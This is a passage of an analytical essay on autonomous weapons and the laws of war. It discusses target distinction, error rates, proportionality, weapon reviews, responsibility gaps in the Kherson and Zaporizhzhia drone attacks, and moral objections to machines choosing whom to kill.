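Uniforms and vehicles can mislead, though. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a reporter who had spent time with Ukrainian drone units described Russian troops operating in civilian vehicles, civilian clothes and Ukrainian uniforms. A civilian's behaviour can be even harder to interpret. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants them for personal gain, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing them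 to help the enemy. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. A guard might not know his motive either, but can challenge or arrest him.

Defenders and critics disagree most clearly about mistakes that a commander can foresee. Suppose an army releases anti-tank weapons where construction crews are working, and the sensors sometimes mistake a bulldozer for a tank. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the attack may be lawful if destroying the tanks is important enough, the army has no more discriminating weapon, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon where they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. No military advantage can excuse an indiscriminate attack. The more permissive reading also stretches the term "incidental damage" by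 applying it to the bulldozer. The term usually means harm to something near the target, but here the weapon would be aiming at the bulldozer.

### How the surroundings change the error rate

The number of such mistakes depends heavily on what else is in the area. The figures in this example are invented for illustration.

Suppose a weapon searches an area containing 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military. Its software recognises 95 percent of the military objects, or 19, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 980 civilian objects, or about 20. Slightly more than half of the objects it selects are therefore civilian, even though its error rates sound low.

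| Military objects among 1,000 | Real targets found | False targets | Share of selections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 20 | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 20 | 9% |

The software is the same in every row. When tested on equal numbers of military and civilian objects, it makes correct selections 98 percent of the time, but on a road near a town it may be wrong half the time. To make nine out of ten selections correct in the area with 20 military objects, engineers would have to cut the rate of false flags from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent without missing more real targets. They could require a closer match before the weapon strikes, but it would then miss more tanks.

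IHL sets no maximum error rate, and Sari's comparison of national military manuals shows that states treat doubt about a target differently. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and the United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. At 49 percent, the average selection in the example would narrowly fail Norway's test and clearly fail the French one. Governments wrote these standards for people judging one target at a time, and a system's confidence may vary widely between matches. But a commander who has only the average could not honestly say that the weapon would probably hit a military target.

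### Surrendering and wounded soldiers

Article 41 protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because he is unconscious, wounded or sick. He loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The article covers people whom the attacker "should" recognise as out of the fight, so failing to notice is not always an excuse.

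A machine that attacks people would have to recognise surrender in many forms. The ICRC notes that the law prescribes no single sign, and that some states regard a white flag as surrender while others take it as a request to talk. Laying down a rifle and raising it to fire may also look alike to a sensor. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that soldiers have to make their surrender clear, so attackers need not guess their intentions, and that some existing autonomous platforms can already recognise gestures such as raised hands. It adds that the law requires less of attackers who can see less. For example, a soldier clearing a trench may have to notice that an enemy is unconscious, while a pilot overhead would not.

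That last argument does not apply to every weapon. A small drone hovering a few metres away may have as good a view as a soldier in the trench, so the people who sent it could hardly claim a pilot's excuse. An unconscious man makes no gesture for the software to recognise. Visible injuries do not reliably show that a soldier is out of the fight either, because a wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. AI Frontiers reports that Russia has sent men back into combat on crutches.

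Article 40 forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that an army might violate this rule by sending swarms against people if the weapons cannot recognise surrender or injury. If Kokhanovskyy's account of ten quadcopters that attacked everything they detected is accurate, it is hard to see how anyone below could have surrendered.

### Proportionality and precautions

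Even a correctly identified military target may be unlawful to attack. The rule of proportionality, set out in Articles 51 and 57, prohibits attacks that the attacker should expect to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

A machine might be able to count the people in its camera's view and estimate the effect of its own warhead. The military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the rest of the battle. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage before an enemy column crosses it but very little afterward, and a drone without a radio link would not receive word that the column had crossed. There is also no formula for how much harm is excessive.

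Sari considers three ways around the problem. The weapon could send its sensor data to a human who makes the assessment, but this would slow the attack and require a communications link. Engineers could try to automate the assessment, but he notes that almost everyone thinks current systems cannot do this. Or they could program the weapon to break off the attack if it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby. This is the most plausible option for a weapon operating alone, but it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness in a city, and the sensors might not detect a family in a cellar.

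Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. If the attack may affect civilians, they must give an effective warning unless circumstances do not permit. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

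"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of military and humanitarian considerations. The ICRC argues that an army cannot use an autonomous weapon's limitations as an excuse. If a piloted drone is available and would let someone stop the strike, the law may require the army to use it. Sari agrees that, other things being equal, people must do the checking where they can do it more reliably, but thinks they may leave it to a capable machine if waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage. In Ukraine, the answer could depend on a unit's equipment. Jamming may make it impossible to supervise a radio-controlled drone, while a drone on a fibre-optic cable could reach the same target with a pilot watching.

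### A fuel tank at a gas station

The Russian software recovered in Zaporizhzhia was probably searching for propane tanks, so a fuel tank is a useful test of these rules. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

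A fuel tank at an army depot is military by nature, but one at a civilian gas station is not, and when in doubt the attacker must presume that it serves only civilians. It meets the first condition if soldiers are filling their trucks from it, or if the attacker has good evidence that they intend to. It meets the second only if destroying it would really hamper them, which it might not if they could fill up at another station nearby. Once the army stops using the station and has no plans to return, the tank is protected again.

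If the tank does qualify, the attacker has to consider who might be at the pumps, how close the nearest homes are, and whether the fire could spread. The ICRC also counts indirect harm that the attacker can reasonably foresee, which could include ambulances running out of fuel. Striking at night, when the station is closed, might reduce the harm. Hitting the army trucks after they leave would be better still, if it offered a similar advantage.

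Software that recognises objects by their shape cannot determine who is buying fuel at a gas station. Someone has to establish that beforehand, and the situation may have changed by the time the drone arrives. In Zaporizhzhia, a person had chosen the gas station in advance, so the lawfulness of the attack depends first on what that person knew. If the planners had no evidence that Ukrainian forces were using the station, the attack was unlawful from the start, and better recognition software would only have made it more likely to succeed.

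### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 obliges a state developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but conducts reviews under its own policy. According to a 2017 paper for the GGE, published by the Department of Defense, the department's lawyers advise on certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. They mainly consider whether the weapon is unlawful in itself. Most questions about targets have to wait for a particular operation.

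The US paper also argues that engineers who program how a weapon will select targets are already dealing with matters that used to arise only on the battlefield, so they may need to consider the law during design. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, argues that the international debate has concentrated on how armies use these weapons and neglected the companies that design and manufacture them.

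Weapons that learn are difficult to review because their software may change after lawyers have examined it. The ICRC says that a state must conduct a new review whenever machine learning changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. It considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". An army whose drones change this way every few weeks would have to review them just as often. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot tell how thorough they were.

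### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known proponent of the view that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge, but a robot has none of these feelings and no need to protect itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait until it is clear whether the car is a threat, since the army would lose only a machine. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the rules. He argued that robots might behave better than soldiers do, though he did not expect them to be perfect.

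The US government makes a related argument about precision. Its 2017 paper mentions munitions that deactivate themselves when they are no longer useful, and defences that shoot down incoming mortar shells. Such defences give a commander time to respond more carefully instead of immediately firing back at where the shells came from. These are real benefits, but none of the examples involves a machine deciding whether a person is a civilian.

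Arkin's comparison also fits some wars better than others. In Ukraine, the alternative to an autonomous drone is often a remote pilot, who is in less immediate danger than a soldier at a checkpoint. The Russian pilots who hunt civilians in Kherson are not acting out of fear. A drone that could attack only tanks would not commit those crimes, which supports Arkin. But the same commanders could program a drone to attack cars, and it could not refuse. A software fault could also affect every drone running the same program, whereas one soldier's panic usually affects only one unit.

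Human weakness would still affect the process if machines were used. Gisel told Gault that automation bias is stronger when people are tired, stressed or in a hurry, "exactly the situation in which soldiers are in". Even if an exhausted officer didn't shoot in panic, they might accept a machine's mistake.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not settle the question. Ukraine's trial of terminal guidance did not test whether software could distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. A Ukrainian soldier who admired the technology told AI Frontiers' reporter that he had seen AI guidance lock onto a target whether or not it was a civilian vehicle. That software leaves the choice of target to a pilot, so his account is weak evidence about weapons designed to select their own targets. No army appears to have published a fair test of Arkin's claim, which would show soldiers and software the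 same scenes, including civilians, decoys and people surrendering, and compare their mistakes.

### Is existing law enough?

At the review conference in November 2026, Russia argued that existing international humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, according to Jurist. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

The United States also holds that existing law provides the framework. In its 2024 submission, it argued that nothing in IHL prohibits a weapon from selecting and attacking targets, and that armies have used such weapons for decades without legal controversy. It suggested that IHL encourages their use where they are more precise and less dangerous to civilians. It feared that new bans would keep armies dependent on "dumb" weapons that do more harm.

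The US government nevertheless wants states to do more than repeat that the law applies. With Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, it has drafted articles explaining how. One would forbid weapons designed to target civilians or to carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm. Another would let a combatant rely on software to identify, select or attack targets if he does so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well he can expect the software to perform, what alternatives he has and how urgent the situation is. The list is sensible, but it sets no limits on area or duration and leaves each army to judge its own diligence.

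The ICRC agrees that existing law imposes strict limits. It wants new rules because governments disagree about what those limits are, and because it thinks the law "does not hold all the answers" to the humanitarian and ethical questions. It cites the history of landmines. The general rules against indiscriminate attacks already applied to mines when states agreed on specific restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996. Most states still found this inadequate, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

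Some of the ICRC's proposals go further than existing law, which answers a sceptical government that might call a treaty unnecessary because the proposals follow from that law. A ban on all weapons that target people, for example, would cover even a weapon that could reliably recognise surrender, if someone managed to build one. The United States would not accept that existing law forbids such a weapon.

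The example of the anti-tank weapon among the bulldozers is a better argument for new rules, because both sides accept Article 51, but one reading of it permits the attack and the other prohibits it. The ICRC's proposed rule, which would keep autonomous weapons away from places where civilians are present, would resolve that disagreement. It would add less protection against an attack like the one in Zaporizhzhia, because existing law already protects a gas station that serves only civilians.

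## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills civilians

An attack on a gas station that serves only civilians is unlawful whether a pilot or software chooses the target. A pilot would be the obvious suspect, but if software chose the target, suspicion falls on the people who launched the drone, commanded the unit, wrote the code or built the parts, and each of them can blame the others. Some philosophers and campaigners argue that in such cases there may be nobody a court or anyone else could fairly blame, a problem known as the accountability gap.

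The term "responsibility gap" covers three situations. In a moral gap, nobody deserves blame, because everyone involved acted reasonably. In a legal gap, somebody deserves blame but a court could not convict them, because no offence covers what they did or the evidence is missing. In an enforcement gap, a court could convict them but nobody brings them to trial. Santoni de Sio (2021) also argued that AI creates several responsibility gaps.

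### The argument, step by step

The idea comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), an essay mainly about civilian machines. In his view, people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that keep learning in use do not fit this arrangement, because their behaviour comes to depend on experience that nobody selected. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. He thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, which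 could not have predicted this.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war. He added the premise that an army fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, since otherwise it treats its enemies "like vermin". His example is an aircraft that decides, for reasons of its own, to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not predict the decision, and may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The commander did not order the bombing and could not control it. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to be held responsible for those choices.

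A crime generally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that an autonomous weapon could carry out the act but could not have the state of mind, and that the people who built or used the weapon might not have it either.

Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for harm only if they had control over it.
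2. Nobody controls which targets a highly autonomous weapon attacks.
3. The weapon cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. Someone must be able to answer for unlawful killing in war.
5. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Few people dispute the third step for any weapon that exists today. The first two are more doubtful.

### Control over the weapon, or over the risk

The second step applies to fewer weapons than the argument's popularity suggests. Sparrow wrote that the autonomous weapons of his day were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The responsibility gap he describes arises only when machines act on something like their own beliefs and values, and no weapon known from Ukraine, Libya or Iran comes close to doing that. Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that learn during use, whereas the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia apparently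 ran software that engineers had trained beforehand. But Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, notes that machine-learning software derives its own rules from data, so no one can fully predict what it will do.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the journal that published Sparrow's, contends that the argument presupposes something incoherent. If a machine really makes decisions, it is hard to see why it would not be responsible for them, and if it only carries out what people built into it, those people remain responsible.

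A more practical objection to the first step is that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon over a town is already culpable, whatever it goes on to attack. In the same way, someone who fires a rifle blindfolded in a crowded street is to blame for firing, even though he does not control whom he hits. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Sparrow replies that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices. But the commander has to answer for his own decision to launch the weapon in that place, given what he knew, not for the weapon's choices.

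This objection is convincing for dangerous weapons but less so for reliable ones. Suppose a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking a civilian vehicle on each flight, and the target is important enough to make the risk lawful. A soldier whose flight goes wrong has behaved no worse than the soldiers whose flights went well. But an official who approves 5,000 flights can expect about five such attacks. The official is to blame if accepting that number was unreasonable. If it was reasonable, the deaths were accidents, and there is a gap in moral responsibility.

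Wars have always had such accidents. Sparrow accepts them and objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find a responsible person. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. The second claim is easier to accept for lifts than for weapons, because people who use lifts share the benefits and the risks, while a family under a drone's flight path bears the risk without benefiting.

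In the hardest case, many people are each slightly careless. For example, an engineer might include too few pictures of delivery vans in the training data, a tester might skip rainy days, and an officer might extend the search by an hour. Each deserves a little blame, so someone is morally responsible, but a court might be unable to convict any of them. Air crashes and industrial accidents raise the same problem. Autonomous weapons make it worse by spreading the decisions behind one strike over more people and more years.

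### What a court would have to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Human Rights Watch concluded that a person who deployed an autonomous weapon would be directly guilty only if they meant to commit a crime with it, but some courts use a broader test. Under the Rome Statute, people also intend a result if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events, which ICC judges have interpreted to mean that the result is almost certain. Additional Protocol I refers to attacking civilians "wilfully". In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that "wilfully" includes recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but not negligence. An operator who sends a weapon to attack army trucks beside a busy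 market, knowing that it often mistakes vans for trucks, might therefore be guilty by the tribunal's standard but not by the ICC's. An operator who had good reason to trust the weapon would not be guilty under either standard.

A commander who orders the launch faces the same questions as the operator. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not order. The prosecutor has to prove that people under the commander's effective control committed a crime, and that the commander knew or should have known about it but failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

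Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to applying the doctrine of command responsibility to autonomous weapons. A weapon cannot commit a crime because it has no intent. Commanders may have had no warning of what it would do. They cannot punish a machine and may be unable to stop it in time. They may also lose effective control when communications fail or the weapon acts too fast.

All four depend on treating the weapon as a subordinate. If it is only a weapon, the subordinates are the soldiers who launch it. A commander who knows that his crews are recklessly releasing a faulty weapon over a town, and does nothing, could be liable in the ordinary way, at least where recklessness is enough for the crews' crime. If the crews were merely careless, they probably committed no war crime, so the doctrine would not apply. This leaves a legal gap, but a smaller one than Human Rights Watch suggests.

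Human Rights Watch also asks whether an unlawful attack by one weapon would put a commander on notice about others of the same model. It should, and more clearly than one soldier's crime would about other soldiers, because copies of a program share its faults. Before the first known incident, however, commanders may have only test results as a warning.

Programmers would be the hardest to prosecute. At the ICC, prosecutors would generally have to show that a programmer gave help intended to make a crime easier to commit. Training a weapon to find ambulances might be enough, but overlooking a bug would not. The ICC cannot try companies.

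Victims could sue the manufacturer instead, which does not require proof of criminal intent. Human Rights Watch studied this option under US law, because US courts are relatively friendly to people seeking damages, and found that the law blocks most such suits. Contractors are usually immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide dangers it knew about. They are also immune for harm done in combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, this immunity protected both the US government and the manufacturer of the ship's air-defence weapon. Sailors had decided to fire, so autonomy did not cause that gap in liability. Even without immunity, victims would have to prove that the weapon was defective, and a civilian's death does not prove this, because IHL permits some incidental deaths.

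The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation. The victims do not have to identify the guilty person. Human Rights Watch accepts that states' responsibility could be established "relatively easily", but it wants individuals punished too, because punishment deters others, recognises the wrong done to the victim, and avoids blaming a whole people. States can also refuse to pay. Foreign governments are usually immune from lawsuits over what their armies do in war, and most international courts can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented.

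### Whether software leaves better evidence

Guterres and Spoljaric expected responsibility to become harder to establish, but with good records it might become easier. Soldiers forget why they fired, or lie about it. A weapon could store the image it saw, how it classified the object, the confidence score and its software version. Engineers could then run the same software on the same image to see whether it selected the target again, which is a test they can't repeat with a soldier.

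Investigators might establish from a weapon's log that its software mistook a van for an army truck without finding out why. As Matthias points out, a neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned, so they have to infer this from its behaviour. The log also doesn't show what people knew when they launched the weapon, so prosecutors need orders, test reports and complaints from other units, all of which are in the army's files.

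Software can also help people avoid responsibility. An opinion piece in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes military AI as a "permission structure" that lets officials approve killings that may be impossible to trace back to them.

### The Kherson drone attacks

On 4 August 2026 a Russian drone chased a 52-year-old vegetable seller named Yuriy through a market in Kherson. He held up a handful of garlic to its camera to show that he was not a soldier. The drone exploded anyway, leaving him with concussion and shrapnel wounds. A reader of the Northern Irish website Slugger O'Toole (2026), writing as El Cavador, used the attack to argue that people debating autonomous weapons have their priorities wrong. A person had watched Yuriy on a live video feed and decided to strike. El Cavador called such attacks "fully attributable" and concluded that the "responsibility gap has become an enforcement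 gap", because no court can take the defendants into custody.

UN investigators' findings agree with most of this. For *They are hunting us* (2025), the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine interviewed 91 people from the area and examined more than 300 videos, 124 of which it matched to a location. Telegram channels linked to the Russian units had published many of the videos over several months, often with threats or jokes, so commanders could hardly say that they did not know about the attacks. The commission concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes and the crime against humanity of murder, and it found no sign that the Russian authorities had tried to stop the attacks.

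By October 2025 the commission had documented drone attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro River, up from 100. Local authorities reported more than 200 deaths since July 2024. In the *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025), the commission wrote that the drones' live cameras left "no doubt about the knowledge and intent of the perpetrators". Prosecutors would find knowledge and intent hardest to prove in a case about an autonomous weapon.

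Calling these drone attacks "fully attributable" is an exaggeration. The commission identified some of the operators and commanders, and the United Nations' *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025) places them all in one formation, the "Dnepr" Group of Forces. But according to the Saudi Gazette, the commission did not accuse any individual of responsibility. A Ukrainian official told IWPR, a conflict-reporting organisation, that identifying specific drone operators is "extremely difficult". The official counted 3,339 criminal proceedings over drone attacks in the Kherson region. For war crimes of all kinds there, Ukraine had opened 35,286 proceedings and named suspects in 88 of them, or about one in 400. Courts had convicted 18 people. A drone's video does not identify its pilot, so some drone cases fail for lack of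 evidence, leaving a legal gap even when a human is at the controls.

Ukrainian prosecutors have identified some drone pilots. In June 2026 they served notices of suspicion in absentia on ten men of Russia's 404th Motor Rifle Regiment, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ten Russians identified over drone "safari" attacks on civilians in Kherson Oblast* (2026). Ukraine's security service, the SSU, published names and call signs. Prosecutors took the case to court, according to Censor.NET's *Investigation completed into 10 Russian military personnel involved in drone attacks*, although El Cavador wrote that the process could go no further. A conviction in absentia would put the facts on record, but the men would not go to prison unless Ukraine captured them or another country handed them over.

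International courts offer little more accountability. The ICC has jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory, but its trials normally require the accused to be present. A special tribunal that Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed in 2025 to set up covers senior leaders' role in the decision to invade, not the actions of drone pilots. El Cavador is therefore right that enforcement is the main failure in Kherson, and that human control did not protect Yuriy.

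This does not refute the argument about autonomous weapons, and El Cavador still thinks a treaty would be worth having. If software had chosen the victims in Kherson, investigators would have had the same trouble reaching suspects in Russia. They would also have lost their best proof of intent, because no pilot would have been watching. The exception would be a weapon that its makers had trained to hunt civilian cars, because its code would be evidence of a plan.

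### Who could answer for the Zaporizhzhia strike

The Zaporizhzhia drone is close to that exception if the Ukrainian account of its recognition code is correct. The table is based on that account.

| Candidate | What a case would have to show | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| The person who chose the gas station | Knew that it was a civilian object | Russian tests reportedly aimed at pumps and propane tanks; no suspect named |
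| The crew that launched the drone | Knew the target was civilian, or knowingly took an unjustified risk | Nothing about what they knew |
| Their commanders | Ordered the attack, or knew of such attacks and failed to act | Repeated tests make ignorance unlikely |
| The programmers | Meant to help the army attack civilian sites | The code reportedly covered propane tanks |
| Nvidia, which made the computer | Knew that it would end up in such a weapon | Says it does not sell the computer in Russia and cannot track resales |
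| Russia | Its forces carried out an unlawful attack | Likely, unless Ukrainian forces were using the station |

If the person who chose the gas station knew that it served only civilians, the attack was already a war crime before the software identified a target. That person would be morally responsible, and the obstacle to holding them legally responsible would mostly be evidence. The deaths are harder to prosecute, because nobody seems to have aimed at the three people who died. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to send an explosive drone among homes with no way to call it off, but recklessness might not meet the ICC's stricter test.

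There would be a moral gap if the same three people had died without anyone deserving blame. That might have happened if soldiers had been refuelling at the station, the planners had checked that the street was normally empty, and the drone had avoided buildings in hundreds of tests.

People chose a gas station and sent a drone to find something there to blow up. That description is more accurate, and more useful to a prosecutor, than Colonel Minaiev's remark that machines were making decisions to strike. Taken literally, the remark would help the defence, because everyone in the table except Russia could say that the decision was not theirs.

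The manufacturer's position would be much the same if a human had been flying the drone. The Chinese company DJI made the drones most often visible in the Kherson attackers' posts. DJI says it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and that it forbids dealers to sell its products for combat.

### Traceable records and named approvers

In August 2026 an essay in *Foreign Policy* proposed that armies make responsibility traceable from a system's design and training to the person who approves lethal force. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt oorlog makkelijker om te beginnen* (2026), a Dutch summary, adds that a human should make the final decision to kill and that investigators should be able to reconstruct how the system worked.

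Such records would mainly help with the legal gap. They would have to include what people knew before launch, such as the target profile, test results, known faults, and limits on area and time. An army can store these at its base, whereas a log inside the drone may not survive the explosion.

Naming one approver for each launch would make it harder for those involved to blame someone else. But an army could also use the approver as a scapegoat, for example by giving a junior officer a few seconds to approve software he has never seen tested. Under a fair rule, approvers would have the information, time and authority to refuse, and would be judged on their own decision rather than on everything the weapon did. A senior official could also agree in advance to answer for any harm a weapon causes, even without being at fault. That agreement might justify a resignation or an apology, but not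 a prison sentence.

Neither measure helps victims when nobody was at fault. Human Rights Watch considered a compensation scheme like the one for vaccine injuries, in which families would have to prove only that the weapon had harmed them. It objected that few governments would agree to this and that paying a victim is not the same as holding someone accountable. Both objections are fair, but compensation may be the only remedy after a true accident, when there is nobody to punish.

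Enforcement depends on who holds the records. The UN commission sent Russia 35 written requests for access, information and meetings, and reported that all remained unanswered. In Kherson it could work around this because people close to the Russian units had posted the pilots' videos online. Investigators would not have this source for a drone that flies without a radio link, because it sends back no video.

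## The moral objection to machines targeting people

Suppose investigators recovered a full record of an attack, showing that an autonomous weapon had killed three enemy soldiers accurately and within the laws of war. No one would have committed a crime, but Guterres and Spoljaric's "moral red line" implies that something would still have gone wrong, because a machine had chosen the people who died.

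Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who died in 2021, made the fullest legal case for this objection. In 2013, as the UN's expert on unlawful killings, he wrote the report that first drew formal international attention to autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *In memoriam Christof Heyns*. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he separated two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether machines can pick targets as lawfully as humans do, which tests might one day settle. The second, "Should they do it?", is whether machines may decide who dies even if they pass those tests. He answered no to the second, even for enemy soldiers, whom the law allows armies to kill.

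### A human decision behind each death

The philosopher Peter Asaro had already reached the same answer in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) by comparing killing in war with criminal justice. He argues that no computer should judge people, however well it performs, because a defendant has a right to question whether a rule fits his case and to appeal to human understanding. In his view, soldiers likewise have a duty to consider the lives they may take, which they can pass to another responsible person but not to a machine. He wants a treaty to require "an informed and considered human decision" in every use of force. Approval by an untrained person clicking through a list of targets would not meet that requirement, because such a person "may be no better than an automaton".

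The comparison with courts is limited, because a defendant gets a hearing and an enemy soldier gets none, even from a human gunner. Heyns concedes that soldiers, unlike judges, are responding to an emergency, but he still thinks someone has to judge that killing is necessary in each case. He compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, which leaves the judge no choice once a defendant meets certain criteria. Legislators who pass such a law decide the fate of people they will never see, as does a commander who activates a weapon before any target has appeared.

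### Mercy and data

Soldiers often spare people whom the law permits them to kill. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a badly damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. An autonomous fighter programmed to attack bombers would have fired. Heyns admits that most people under attack have no real chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity, but he thinks even the hope of doing so matters, and that this hope disappears when the enemy is a machine.

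Yuriy, the vegetable seller in Kherson, made this appeal when he held up his garlic to a drone's camera, and the pilot attacked him anyway. A human attacker can show mercy or malice, and a machine has neither. Whether people are safer with human attackers depends on how often soldiers hold back and how often they murder. Stigler's story, which Heyns himself calls extraordinary, is not enough to answer this. An army could also program a weapon to show some restraint, for instance by ignoring anyone running away. That would save lives, but as a general policy rather than as mercy towards a particular person.

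Human Rights Watch makes another version of the objection, arguing that autonomous weapons dehumanise their targets because their algorithms "reduce people to data points". This describes a target profile fairly well, but armies reduced people to data long before they had such weapons. A gunner receives coordinates, and a radar operator sees a dot. Israel's Lavender program used data to flag people as suspected militants, and officers approved the attacks. If the wrong is treating a person as data, a hurried human approval does little to remove it.

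### The same deaths by shell and by drone

A gun crew could kill three soldiers in a trench by firing a shell at its coordinates, without seeing them. A commander could kill the same three by sending an autonomous drone to attack anyone in the trench. Neither the gunners nor the commander would recognise the victims as individuals or be able to show them mercy in the last seconds.

The cases differ in how much the human decided. The gunners knew where their shell would land and roughly when. A commander who confines the drone to that trench for the next five minutes has decided almost as much, but one who lets it search the whole district until dark has made no judgement about these three men. The moral difference therefore seems to depend more on the scope of the human decision than on a machine's involvement in the last step.

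Heyns would probably accept much of this, because he did not require a human to approve every shot. He described a weapon that enters a building to kill one enemy commander whom a human has identified and spares the civilians inside. He thought this might be acceptable, because the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after launch.

In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow, who had earlier argued that killer robots create a responsibility gap, looked for a difference that would hold up under such comparisons. He began with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we do to someone intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject", that is, as a person and not as an obstacle. An officer who launches a cruise missile at distant coordinates probably does not know whom it will kill, and neither does a soldier who lays a mine. If they can meet Nagel's standard, so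 can an officer who launches an autonomous weapon.

Sparrow concludes that sending a robot to kill is wrong because of what it expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, but it is a war crime because people commonly understand it to show contempt. He argues that most people see sending a robot to kill the same way. He admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer", since such understandings can change and people may get used to these weapons, as they have to missiles.

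His argument also needs evidence that people object to the act itself, not just to the mistakes a machine might make. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, tries to isolate this opposition by asking whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. These questions are better than asking whether someone opposes killer robots, but a person who worries only about accidents could still say yes to all three.

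### A machine that kills fewer civilians

If a raid with piloted drones would kill ten civilians and the same raid with autonomous weapons would kill four, anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on principle has to accept six more deaths. No army has shown that it has an autonomous weapon that would reduce civilian deaths in this way, but the roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do.

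If software recognises civilians better than soldiers do, Asaro would have the soldiers consult it and then decide for themselves. This is a good answer when there is time and a working radio link. It fails under jamming or when a decision has to come within seconds, which is when armies most want autonomy.

Heyns accepted that protecting human dignity could mean failing to save lives. He pointed out that human rights law forbids torturing a suspect even if it would reveal where a bomb is. He also cited a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law allowing the defence minister to order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. The court reasoned in part that shooting down the plane would violate the dignity of the people on board, even if it might save people on the ground.

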